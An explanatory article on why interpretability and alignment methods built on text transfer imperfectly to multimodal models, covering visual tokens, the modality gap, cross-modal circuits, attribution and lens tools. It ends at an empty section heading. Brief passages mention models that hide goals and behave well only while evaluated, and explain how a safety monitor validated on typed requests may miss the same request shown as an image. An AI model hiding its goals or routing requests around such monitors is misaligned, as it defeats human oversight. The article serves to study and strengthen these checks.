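# Why interpretability and alignment become harder when models combine modalities and move to world-model architectures

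## How multimodal models are built, and what interpretability and alignment need from them

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes, and alignment is the effort to make a network pursue what people intend. Researchers developed most of both fields' methods on language models, which take text and produce text. Many current models also take images, and some take sound or video. Each kind of input or output is a modality, and a model that handles several is multimodal. Other groups, many of them in robotics, build world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change under given actions. The methods developed on text only partly carry over to multimodal models and world models, and much of the difficulty comes from the form in which images and sound enter the network.

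### From text to activations

Nearly all of these models are transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for Gemma 3, a family of models from Google DeepMind, has about 262,000 entries (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). During training, the model learns a vector, or row of numbers, for each entry. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the version with four billion parameters, in which each vector has 2,560 numbers.

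The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (34 in this version of Gemma 3), and each layer updates the vector at every token position. Attention brings in information from other positions, so that the vector at "bank" can pick up something from "river" earlier in the sentence. A small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each position's vector separately. The layer adds both results to what was already there. Leaving out some rescaling steps:

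vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

An activation is the vector at one layer and position for one input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the update is additive, because this lets a researcher split a late activation into the contributions of single components. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every entry on the token list. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next.

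### An encoder and an adapter

Adding images takes the least compute when you start from a finished language model. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak et al., 2026) describes the usual method. A separately pretrained network, the encoder, turns the image into a series of vectors. A small learned mapping, often a single linear layer or a shallow MLP, converts each vector to the width of the language model's own vectors. The results are visual tokens, each representing a patch or region of the image, and the language model processes them in one sequence with the word tokens. In most of their experiments, Krojer and colleagues trained only the mapping, adjusting it until the language model gave high probability to the words of the correct caption. The combined system is called an adapter model, and if it takes images and text together and answers in text, it is also a vision-language model (VLM).

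Gemma 3's image encoder, SigLIP, has about 417 million parameters and accepts only squares of 896 × 896 pixels, so software resizes each picture first. The encoder divides the square into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives a 64 × 64 grid, and produces a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the next step. To reduce computation, the model averages each block of 4 × 4 neighbouring vectors into one, leaving a 16 × 16 grid, and a linear projection brings the remaining 256 vectors to the language model's width. Each visual token therefore covers 56 × 56 pixels, but only loosely, because attention inside the encoder has already mixed in information from the rest of the picture. Google DeepMind's developers found that the fixed resolution made some text unreadable and some small objects disappear, so they added a procedure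 that, when needed, cuts an image into crops and encodes each one separately.

Anyone can read the tokens of a typed sentence one by one, and the token for "dog" has the same entry in the model's vocabulary every time. The 256 visual tokens of a photograph are rows of 2,560 numbers that don't come from a vocabulary. Two photographs of the same dog give different rows, and because the borders between rows follow a grid, one row may cover an ear and a bit of sofa. Yang and colleagues call activations on image tokens "opaque" and those on text directly interpretable, although Krojer and colleagues could match 68% of the visual tokens they examined to fitting words. A picture also gives researchers much more to examine than a typed sentence, because it produces 256 activations of 2,560 numbers at each of 34 layers, or about 22 million numbers in total.

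Sound can enter in the same way. In the two smallest Gemma 4 models (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026), an audio encoder processes a recording in 40-millisecond chunks and passes the language model continuous vectors, which again are not drawn from a fixed list.

### Images as codes

Images can also have their own list of tokens. An image tokenizer learns a codebook, a numbered set of vectors, and replaces each small region of the picture with the number of one of those vectors. The model in *Emu3* (2024) represents a 512 × 512 image as 4,096 codes from a codebook of 32,768. Its transformer was trained from scratch on text, images and video, only to predict the next token, whether text or visual. Models trained on several modalities from the start, like this one, are called natively multimodal. When the model predicts image codes, a decoder turns them back into a picture,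 so next-token prediction can be used both to describe images and to produce them.

Codes are compact but lose information. Picking one of 32,768 entries takes 15 bits, so Emu3's codes for an image take up less than 8 kilobytes, about a hundredth of the size of the raw pixels. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) identifies the tokenizer as the bottleneck of such designs, since it discards information before the transformer receives anything. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Meituan's LongCat team, in *LongCat-Next* (2026), stacked several codes per region, with each code correcting what the previous ones missed, and treated audio in a similar way at 12.5 steps per second. A team at Kuaishou reported in the *Kelix Technical Report* (2026) that its codes matched continuous vectors on image understanding. Both teams tested their own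 systems on benchmarks, so the results are decent evidence that the loss need not hurt scores, but weaker evidence that nothing important is lost.

Codes are easier to interpret than continuous visual tokens but harder to interpret than words. A researcher can count codes and collect every image in which code 20,417 occurs, which is impossible with continuous visual tokens. But unlike the word "dog", code 20,417 has no meaning that people have agreed on.

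### Text prediction with diffusion

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Transfusion*, kept images continuous and still had one transformer produce both modalities. For text it predicts the next token. For images it uses diffusion, in which a network learns to undo noise: training mixes a random amount of noise into the image's vectors, and the network has to predict the noise. The two tasks share one objective:

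total loss = text loss + λ × image loss

where λ sets how much the images count. In use, the model writes text token by token until it produces a marker that opens an image. The program then appends a block of pure noise, the model removes a little of it from all patches at once, and this repeats until a clean image remains and text generation resumes. Text positions can draw only on what came earlier, while patches of the same image draw on each other in both directions. Each denoising step overwrites the previous one, so the sequence keeps no record of how the picture took shape.

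In a controlled comparison with a discrete-code design, Zhou and colleagues' models generated better images with less than a third of the computation, and matched it on captioning with about a fifth. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, took up the same scheme for a different reason. Most multimodal projects start from a finished language model, which makes it hard to tell what the images taught the model and what it had already learned from text. So they trained their transformer from scratch on text, video, captioned images and video with labelled actions. (Even here the image encoder was a ready-made one, with its parameters fixed.)

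The labels do not match the designs neatly. Gemma 3 has an encoder and a projection like any adapter model, but its language model trained on images as well as text from the beginning. Google DeepMind describes Gemma 4 as natively multimodal, although most sizes keep fixed encoders. The 12-billion-parameter version has no encoders. A single matrix multiplication turns raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels into visual tokens, and each 40-millisecond chunk of sound goes in as 640 numbers after a similar projection. The transformer must therefore do all of an encoder's work in the same layers that process text.

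The leading commercial models accept images but output only text. All current Claude models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, take text and images and produce text, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. GPT-6 Astra does the same and supports neither audio nor video, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. All five sizes of Gemma 4 take text and images, and three also take audio. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) lists the Chinese models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 as models trained on mixed modalities from the start. Outsiders can inspect activations only in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This is one reason interpretability papers use Gemma so often.

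### What interpretability researchers look for

An activation is hard to read because most of its 2,560 numbers don't have a single meaning. One neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in activations that correspond to something identifiable, such as "dog" or "refusal". Barez and colleagues ask for causal evidence as well as correlation: turning a feature up or down should change the behaviour connected with it.

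Superposition is the leading hypothesis for why single neurons respond to several unrelated features. A space with 2,560 dimensions can hold only 2,560 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, so a network can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and neurons can come to respond to unrelated features in other ways too.

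A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a model's activations. To test whether a layer encodes a sentence's tense, a researcher collects the layer's activations for past-tense and present-tense sentences and trains the probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains information about tense, but the model may not use it.

Probes need someone to choose the quantity in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of a very large dictionary, then rebuilds the activation from those few. The standard version minimises

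reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active features

and the second term pushes most features to zero. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for from the inputs that activate it most, and some of the features they extract turn out to play no causal part in what the model does.

A transcoder is built similarly, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, using only a few active features. Researchers can use it to trace how features in one layer produce features in the next. In their study of Gemma 3, Yang and colleagues kept only the 48 strongest features active at each position and tracked the transcoder's remaining error as a separate term.

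A circuit is the set of components in a network, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. To find one, Yang and colleagues replaced every MLP with its transcoder, fixed the attention patterns at their values for one prompt, calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones, and had human experts group the important features. A circuit found this way describes only one prompt and can miss parallel routes to the same answer.

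Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The best-known target is the refusal direction, which separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. Adding this direction to the activations makes refusals more likely, and removing it makes them less likely. Steering also works as a test of the other tools, because a supposed feature explains little if altering it doesn't change the model's behaviour.

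These tools were developed mostly for text. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the multimodal work in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, leaving out models that both interpret and generate images because they knew of no mechanistic studies of them. They judged that many text tools would transfer with moderate changes, but that extracting circuits for particular tasks was still an open problem. Yang and colleagues published their circuits for Gemma 3 a year later.

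### What alignment training does, and what it cannot check

Next-token training teaches a model to continue text, so developers train it further to help people and decline to do harm. In the simplest kind of further training, the model learns to reproduce good answers from people or another model. For Gemma 3, the answers came from a larger teacher model, and the smaller model learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

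Preference training needs only comparisons between outputs. People judge which of several outputs is better, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and further training steers the main model towards outputs with high predicted reward. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes rewards of this kind alongside more mechanical ones for code that runs and correct solutions to mathematics problems. Emu3's developers applied preference training to images. They had the model generate eight to ten images for each prompt, three people scored the images for visual appeal and fit to the prompt, and the best and worst formed a training pair. Their method, direct preference optimization, learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. Human evaluators preferred the results, but the score on GenEval, an automated test of whether images match their prompts, fell from 0.66 to 0.64. The developers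 suspected that the people scoring the images had mostly rewarded visual appeal.

A third approach, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 as constitutional AI, uses principles written by developers. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to these principles, then trains on the revisions. A model can also use the principles to choose between two answers, which produces preference data without asking people to judge each pair.

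The training signal depends on outputs, whatever the source of the standard, but two models can give the same outputs on every training and test prompt for different reasons. Interpretability should help distinguish them, for instance by detecting hidden goals in a model that behaves well only while it is being evaluated. Barez and colleagues describe finding intents hidden from outputs as one case where looking inside a model becomes necessary. Another is showing that a model lacks an ability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that an ability is present. Interpretability can also help explain failures. Yang and colleagues, for example, traced a hallucination about a six-fingered hand through Gemma 3's features. Both uses take substantial effort, and Barez and colleagues warn that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour it produces.

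Interpretability should also help check whether a model learned what its designers intended. A model that refuses a dangerous typed request may have learned to recognise the danger, or only the wording that usually accompanies it. Tests with typed prompts may never show which it learned. A researcher who has found the feature behind the refusal can show the model a photograph of the same request and see whether the feature activates.

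## How a model combines images, sound and text internally

A feature found using text can be tested with a photograph only if the model represents the pictured danger and the written one in the same way. The same applies to other concepts. A model could have a single concept of "dog" that a photograph, a bark and the typed word all activate, or a separate concept for each modality. A "single concept" could mean that image and text vectors for dogs lie close together, that the vectors for dogs relate to those for cats and cars in the same way in both modalities, or that the same components process both modalities. A model can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. In the models tested so far, image and text vectors often lie in separate regions, their arrangements match only roughly, and largely different components process them.

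### The modality gap

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known attempt to put images and text in one space. One encoder turns an image into a vector, a second encoder turns a caption into a vector with equally many numbers, and the model scales both to length 1. Training uses batches of matched pairs. It pushes each image towards a higher cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) with its own caption than with the other captions in the batch. For image vector xᵢ and caption vectors yⱼ, the contrastive loss is

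−log [ exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ) ]

and CLIP averages this with the same expression for matching captions to images. The temperature τ sets how heavily the loss punishes near misses. CLIP learned a value of 1/100.

*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP's image vectors occupy one region and its caption vectors another, so a photograph of a dog is far from the words "a photo of a dog". Across 5,000 captioned photographs, the distance between the average image vector and the average caption vector was 0.82, which is large for vectors of length 1. The training loss permits this gap because it only compares similarities. A caption has to be closer to its own image than the other captions are, which is possible even if every image is far from every caption.

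Liang and colleagues traced the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings to two causes. First, a network with random weights maps nearly all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained image network, the average cosine similarity between two outputs was 0.99. The cone depends on the random weights, so CLIP's two encoders start in different cones. A gap can appear even within one modality, since 25 randomly initialized copies of a single network produced 25 different cones from the same data. Second, the contrastive loss keeps CLIP's two cones apart. When the researchers moved the image and text clusters closer together after training, the loss rose at CLIP's temperature, though at higher temperatures closing the gap lowered it. They also trained two small versions of CLIP from scratch. In the one with ordinary starting weights, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they first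 rotated the caption embeddings onto the image embeddings, which left a gap of about 0.04, and training widened it to 0.75.

The cause of the modality gap is still unsettled. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation in which the gap appeared even without the factors that earlier accounts had blamed, and therefore proposes the name "contrastive gap". *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including mismatched pairs and insufficient training. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as common in CLIP-like models.

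The best width for the gap between modalities varies by task, so a wide gap doesn't indicate a bad model. Liang and colleagues improved accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5% by narrowing the gap, but widening it helped on another image test and made CLIP give offensive labels to photographs of faces less often. The gap is also weak evidence of whether a model shares concepts across modalities, because two clusters can have identical internal arrangements and still sit apart.

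The gap can still make a tool fail. Suppose a probe scores a vector x as w · x + b and classifies it as "dog" when the score is positive. If every image vector equals the matching text vector plus a constant offset Δ, each image's score differs from the matching text's score by w · Δ. When that term is large and negative, a probe trained on text misses every pictured dog, even though the dog direction is the same for images and text. Subtracting each modality's average vector would fix this, provided the constant offset is the only difference.

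### How far separately trained models agree

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much stronger proposal that as networks grow and train on more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever the modality of their training data. The paper argues that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so capable models have less room to differ. In one example, models that learn only which words occur together arrange colours roughly as human perception does, and so do representations built from which colours occur together in images.

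Two models with different vector widths can't be compared number by number, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbourhoods. They took Wikipedia images with their captions, 1,024 pairs in all. For each pair, a vision model picks the ten most similar images and a language model picks the ten most similar captions. The score is

(number of pairs on both lists) / 10

averaged over the dataset. Random lists would score about 0.01, and identical arrangements would score 1. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining difference was noise or a real disagreement. They also conceded that some information exists in only one modality, since it is hard to see what image would convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

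With only 1,024 pairs, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1% of the dataset, and some of them aren't very similar to the starting item. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement in *Back into Plato's Cave* with up to 15 million pairs. The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while scores for pairs of models within one modality were far more stable. With more candidates, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model might match the photograph's caption with another description of the same make. Agreement held steady when Koepke and colleagues always compared the nearest 1% instead of a fixed number of neighbours, which shows that the models share broad categories but order the items within them differently.

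Longer captions don't remove the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for a standard image collection. Agreement between language and vision models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words and stayed well below the agreement between two vision models. They found the same loss of fine-grained agreement for sound and video. The trend towards convergence has also weakened. Recent language models that score better on reasoning tests don't show higher agreement with vision models, although the trend partly continues if the language models are ranked by how well they predict text.

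Results also depend on the measure. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all pairwise similarities and gives most weight to the few largest patterns of variation. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that a model's performance is linked to its agreement with other models only when agreement is measured by neighbour overlap, and that Huh and colleagues themselves saw only a very weak trend with CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an "Aristotelian" version in which only local neighbourhoods converge. According to Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, this version is based on the finding that a statistical correction largely removes the growth of CKA with model size but leaves the growth of neighbour overlap. Koepke and colleagues answer that ten neighbours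 out of about a thousand are hardly local. Shi and colleagues object that the evidence for the original hypothesis meets one of the weakest standards of agreement, although the hypothesis itself requires a very demanding one.

A high CKA score can also have little to do with learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 with each other and trained ones only 0.612, so some of the similarity comes from the shared architecture. Bangachev and colleagues found higher agreement for common English words than for rare ones, which suggests that agreement between models is highest for the inputs they were trained on most often. This is a problem for safety research because dangerous cases are usually rare.

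The best evidence for shared concepts comes from interventions. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each word, the direction at a chosen layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They did this for Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and for the image patches of Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model. Using 1,446 words, they fitted a rotation that maps Llama's directions onto Qwen3-VL's. They then subtracted Llama's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant", two words left out of the fitting, rotated the result and added it to the patches of a dog photograph. Qwen3-VL then answered "elephant". When they placed two dog photographs side by side and added vectors from four language models to one half of the picture, the answer changed for that half alone in 92% of tests.

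This is more than a correlation, but Qwen3-VL was trained on images with text, so its image patches were already connected to words. Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never received text. The rotated vectors still raised the right category, at 23% of the strength of the classifier's own vectors, and two thirds of the effect also went to related categories. This fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that models agree in outline. Vision models trained without categories or captions showed no such match.

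### One task, two circuits

These comparisons concern where a model puts its concepts. A model could place "dog" identically in both modalities and still use different components to count dogs in a photograph and in a list. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, tested this inside three vision-language models: Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters, Pixtral with 12 billion and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. They wrote five tasks in two versions each:

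| Task | Text version | Image version |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | a list of objects | a picture of the objects |
| Arithmetic | a typed sum such as "56 + 14" | the sum written on a white background |
| Spatial ordering | a description of coloured objects | a rendered scene |
| Factual recall | the name of a person or landmark | a photograph |
| Sentiment | a caption | the scene itself |

The models were usually more accurate on the text version. Each prompt has three parts: the data (the list or picture), the query (the question about it, such as "How many bananas are there?"), and the last token, where the model produces its answer.

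To find the circuit for a task, Nikankin and colleagues paired each prompt with another that has a different answer. A component (an attention head or a single MLP neuron, at one position) matters if giving it the activation from the other prompt moves the model away from the correct answer. Testing millions of components one by one would take too long, so they estimated all the effects together:

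importance ≈ | (activation on the other prompt − activation on this one) × average gradient |

The gradient measures how fast the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong answer changes with the activation. The researchers averaged it over five blends of the two prompts. They then kept the highest-ranking components, gave all the rest their activations from the other prompt, and measured how much of the task survived:

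faithfulness = (score gap with the circuit intact − score gap with everything replaced) / (score gap in the full model − score gap with everything replaced)

The circuit was the smallest set of components with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, it contained 7% of the components for the text version and 15% for the image version, which has more positions to cover.

The text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components on average, after a correction for the overlap that random circuits of the same size would have. They shared almost none at the data positions, which is unsurprising for such different inputs. The overlap was only 12% at the query, even though its words are practically the same in both versions, and 38% at the last token. Gemma 3, whose language model trained on images from the start, also had separate circuits, so joint training doesn't by itself merge them.

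Different components can still do the same job. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by building hybrid circuits, such as an image circuit with the query part of the text circuit. Swapping the query or answer parts hardly affected faithfulness, but swapping the data parts reduced it to the level of randomly chosen components. So the two modalities differ mainly in how the model processes the picture or the list itself, and the later steps are functionally similar.

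This suggested that accuracy is lower on images because visual tokens become similar to the matching text tokens too late. The similarity grows from layer to layer, but much of the increase comes after information has already passed to later positions. Nikankin and colleagues tested this with back-patching, in which they ran each image prompt twice, saved the visual tokens' activations from a late layer on the first run, and inserted them at an earlier layer on the second. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap to text. The gains varied widely, with Pixtral improving by 17.8 points on sentiment and Qwen2-VL by 0.3 on factual recall. Some of the improvement may be due to selection, since the researchers tried many pairs of layers and kept the best. But similar back-patching on text prompts helped less in about 79% of cases, which is consistent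 with the visual tokens' similarity to text developing too late.

### What this means for a safety check validated on text

A developer could build a monitor that reads the heads and neurons that recognise a typed request for a dangerous recipe. If dangerous requests behave like the five tasks Nikankin and colleagues studied, the model would process a photograph of the same request mostly through other components. The monitor could then make no errors on text and still never respond to a picture. Editing the model has the same weakness, because disabling the components that retrieve a dangerous fact when its subject is named may not stop the model from retrieving that fact from a photograph.

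A monitor is more likely to work at the last token than at the data positions, because the circuits overlap most at the last token and their parts are interchangeable there. It still can't simply reuse the same list of neurons, since most of them differ between modalities even at that position. The choice of layer also matters, because a feature that fires in an early layer for typed words may fire for a picture only in a much later layer, or too weakly to cross a threshold set on text.

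All this is an extrapolation, because none of the study's five tasks involved a harmful request, a refusal or sound, and every answer was a single word. The obvious precaution is to validate a check on paired prompts that present the same content as typed text, as an image and, where the model accepts audio, as speech. This takes little work compared with finding the circuit.

Testing each modality separately still leaves out their combinations, because the activations for an image can depend on the words that come before it. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) showed this with pictures of coloured shapes. When the question preceded the picture, a probe on the visual tokens could tell which shapes the question was about, but without the question it did no better than chance. The researchers also extracted the direction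 that marks a relevant object and added it to the activations for a blue cross while asking how many green shapes there were. The model answered "2", although the picture contained only one green shape. A concept vector measured on pictures alone would miss this marking.

### Why separate explanations miss combinations

Most tools for explaining a model's decision give each part of the input a share of the credit. Even when the shares are correct, they can hide how the parts worked together.

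Take a program that checks captions. The first input is 1 if the photograph shows a dog and 0 if it shows a cat, and the second is 1 if the caption reads "dog" and 0 if it reads "cat". The program outputs 1 when they disagree, a function called exclusive-or. Compare it with a program that outputs the average of its two inputs. Assume that each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the other. The expected output then depends on which inputs you know:

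| Known inputs | Exclusive-or at (1, 0) | Average at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Both programs raise the output from 0.5 to 1. Shapley values, a standard way to divide credit that comes from game theory, average an input's contribution over the possible orders of revealing the inputs. Under exclusive-or, the photograph adds 0 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second:

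(0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25

Under the average, it adds 0.25 either way:

(0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25

The second input gets the same credit as the first in both programs. The two explanations are therefore identical, 0.25 for each input, although under exclusive-or neither input alone carries any information about the output. An interaction term tells the programs apart:

both − first only − second only + neither

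It equals 0.5 for exclusive-or and 0 for the average. It is easy to compute for two inputs, but an image with 256 visual tokens and a 20-word question form 5,120 pairs of one visual token and one word, before counting larger combinations.

In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) argues that researchers should stop relying on single-modality explanations for multimodal models. The main example is a model that predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a patient's notes. One tool produces a heatmap over the lungs, and another highlights "cough" in the notes. A doctor would find both plausible and might conclude that the X-ray confirmed the diagnosis. But the model may have relied on the word "cough" alone, because it often accompanied pneumonia in the training data. The heatmap would then be misleading, and the doctor couldn't tell from the two explanations.

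Agarwal proposes three requirements for a multimodal explanation. The first concerns influence. Replace one modality with a neutral substitute, such as a blank image, and measure how much the model's output changes (Δf) and how much the explanation for that modality changes (ΔE). For some constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0, every input should satisfy

ΔE ≥ α · Δf − β

The second requirement is faithfulness. Keeping only the highlighted parts of a modality should preserve the output, and removing them should change it considerably. The third is stability. A small change to one modality that preserves its meaning should barely alter the explanation for any modality. Agarwal shows a captioning model failing this requirement. Slightly altering a photograph of a dog left the caption unchanged but moved the concept "memes" above "puppy" and "labrador" in the explanation.

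The first requirement is too weak for the case that motivates it. If the model ignored the X-ray, Δf is 0, and the inequality holds however much the heatmap changes. Agarwal wants the explanation to show no influence here, but that would require an upper limit on ΔE as well as a lower one. The faithfulness requirement works better here, because covering the highlighted lung would leave the prediction unchanged and show that the heatmap is wrong. The result of such a test also depends on the value that replaces the removed input. In the caption checker at (1, 0), replacing the second input with a "neutral" 0 changes nothing, so the caption would appear irrelevant even though the answer depended equally on both inputs.

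Nikankin and colleagues isolated sets of components that preserved over 80% of performance on image tasks, and exchanged parts of them between modalities with predictable effects. Later researchers also traced circuits in Gemma 3 with transcoders. These results contradict Agarwal's general claim that multimodal models have no analogue of circuits because influence between modalities runs through diffuse pathways that researchers can't isolate and swap. A narrower version of the claim still holds, because Nikankin and colleagues' circuits lie inside the language model and leave out the image encoder, where much of the visual processing happens. Their circuits also cover only short questions about a single image, and models that join their modalities in other ways may be harder to separate into circuits.

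### Models that answer without the image

The X-ray example is hypothetical, but in 2026 several groups measured how well models answer image questions without the image. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports accuracies of 49–60% without the image and 57–94% with it. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were tested on 4,751 questions without the image, and at least one model answered correctly on 2,190 of them (46%). Five attempts per question make a lucky guess more likely, especially since well over half of the questions were multiple-choice or yes/no. The most extreme result is in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), where models still averaged about 95% on questions about ordinary scenes when the pictures were replaced with noise. They scored much lower on questions about scenes that contradict common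 sense, where the most likely answer is wrong.

Some of this is due to flaws in the tests. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test on which a version of Gemma 4 scored 100% without any images, because the layout of the question revealed the answer. On other tasks in the same study, removing the images lowered scores by up to 60 percentage points. Careful wording can remove most of the shortcut. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports a test with controlled question wording, on which six open-weight models' scores fell to between 1% and 9% without the image. The same models scored 40–69% with the image on the easiest version of the test.

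A high score without the image shows that the questions can be answered without it, but the model may still use the image when it has one. Gradually damaging the image comes closer to measuring whether it does. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the model LLaVA answered 94% of yes/no questions correctly with intact images, 88% with about half of the image blacked out and 78% with about three quarters blacked out. With no image, it answered "no" every time and scored 50%. So LLaVA depended on the image but needed surprisingly little of it. A more direct test would change only the detail that decides the answer and check whether the model's answer changes too.

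Even that test can't distinguish a model that failed to extract a detail from one that extracted it but didn't use it. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) examined the vectors that later positions retrieve from image tokens through attention. In LLaVA-OneVision, these vectors contained enough information to outline objects and to match points between pictures. The information for outlining objects peaked in the middle layers and then dropped steeply. On questions about artistic style, the information needed for the right answer was present inside the model but missing from its output in 33.3% of cases.

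## Reading image and audio tokens with tools made for text

A researcher who suspects that a model holds information it leaves out of its answers has to read the model's activations. For text, researchers mostly do this with sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and lenses (which translate an activation into words). All three also work on images, and lenses and sparse autoencoders work on sound, though they often have to be adapted first. Explaining the results takes much more labour and computing time than it does for text.

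### From activations to words

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies a model's last step too early. Normally the model rescales the final activation, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which holds one vector for each entry on the token list, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The logit lens does the same with an activation h from an earlier layer:

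word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(h))

where norm is the rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The top words are what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", you could check at which layer "Paris" first comes out on top. A simpler variant, EmbeddingLens, looks for the closest match among the vectors the model uses for tokens at its input.

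The logit lens shows which tokens an activation predicts, which is a problem at image positions. Adapter training usually rewards the model only for predicting the caption, so the activation at an image patch isn't trained to predict anything in particular. In Krojer and colleagues' example, a picture of printed words, the logit lens returned "es" or "potato" at a patch showing "couch". These could follow the word but don't describe the patch. Tokens also make poor labels, since a word like "belfry" is split into "b", "elf" and "ry". And the lens works best in late layers, where activations are already close to the output.

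Krojer and colleagues' method, LatentLens, compares visual tokens with words in context. They ran about three million short descriptions of picture regions through the language model without any images and stored the words' activations at eight layers, keeping up to 20 for each token. The stored activation for "clocks" might come from "stone tower with gold clocks", so it also reflects the tower and the gold. LatentLens then computes the cosine similarity between a visual token and every stored activation, across all layers, and returns the five closest. Building this index takes about 13 hours and 26 gigabytes per language model, and searching it takes 29 milliseconds per image. When the index used 1% of the descriptions, the average share of readable tokens in three of the models fell only from 72% to 67%.

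The full test covered 15 vision-language models. Krojer and colleagues built nine from three language models and three image encoders, and the other six were existing models with up to 72 billion parameters. Averaged over models and layers, LatentLens found a fitting word for 68% of visual tokens, EmbeddingLens for 32% and the logit lens for 24%. A researcher using only the logit lens would have concluded that about three quarters of visual tokens were unreadable. Tuned Lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer, scored lower than the plain logit lens on three of the four models where Krojer and colleagues tried it.

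These percentages depend on what counts as fitting. GPT-5 judged each case from the five words and the image, which had a red box around the patch and its neighbours. It counted a token as readable if at least one word named something in the box, was more loosely related to it, or named something elsewhere in the picture. This generous standard explains only a small part of the 68%, because a model whose mapping had barely started training scored about 12%. The researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 84% of them.

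Some of the remaining failures came from the tool itself. LatentLens at first did badly on several existing models, finding fitting words for only 33–35% of tokens in two of the larger ones. In November 2026 Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to "hub neighbours", a few stored activations that were closest to most visual tokens whatever the picture showed. Rescaling each dimension by its own average and spread, separately for images and text, removed the hubs. LatentLens then found fitting words for roughly 50–80% of tokens in every layer of the three worst-affected models.

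A matching word does not prove that the model uses the concept. High similarity to "clocks" means the visual token points in nearly the same direction as the stored activation, but later layers may ignore that direction. Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether the concepts they read from the tokens affect the model's answers. The exact words are also partly arbitrary. Retraining the same mapping from a different random start changed about half of the five nearest matches, although the new ones had similar meanings.

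Readability also depends on the training task. When Krojer and colleagues trained a mapping only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, the share of readable tokens fell by 34 percentage points. The words that still matched were generic, such as "upper" and "background". Training on captioning seems to make the activations of visual tokens more word-like, so a model trained to act rather than describe may be much harder to read this way.

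### Hearing "Watergate" in the middle layers

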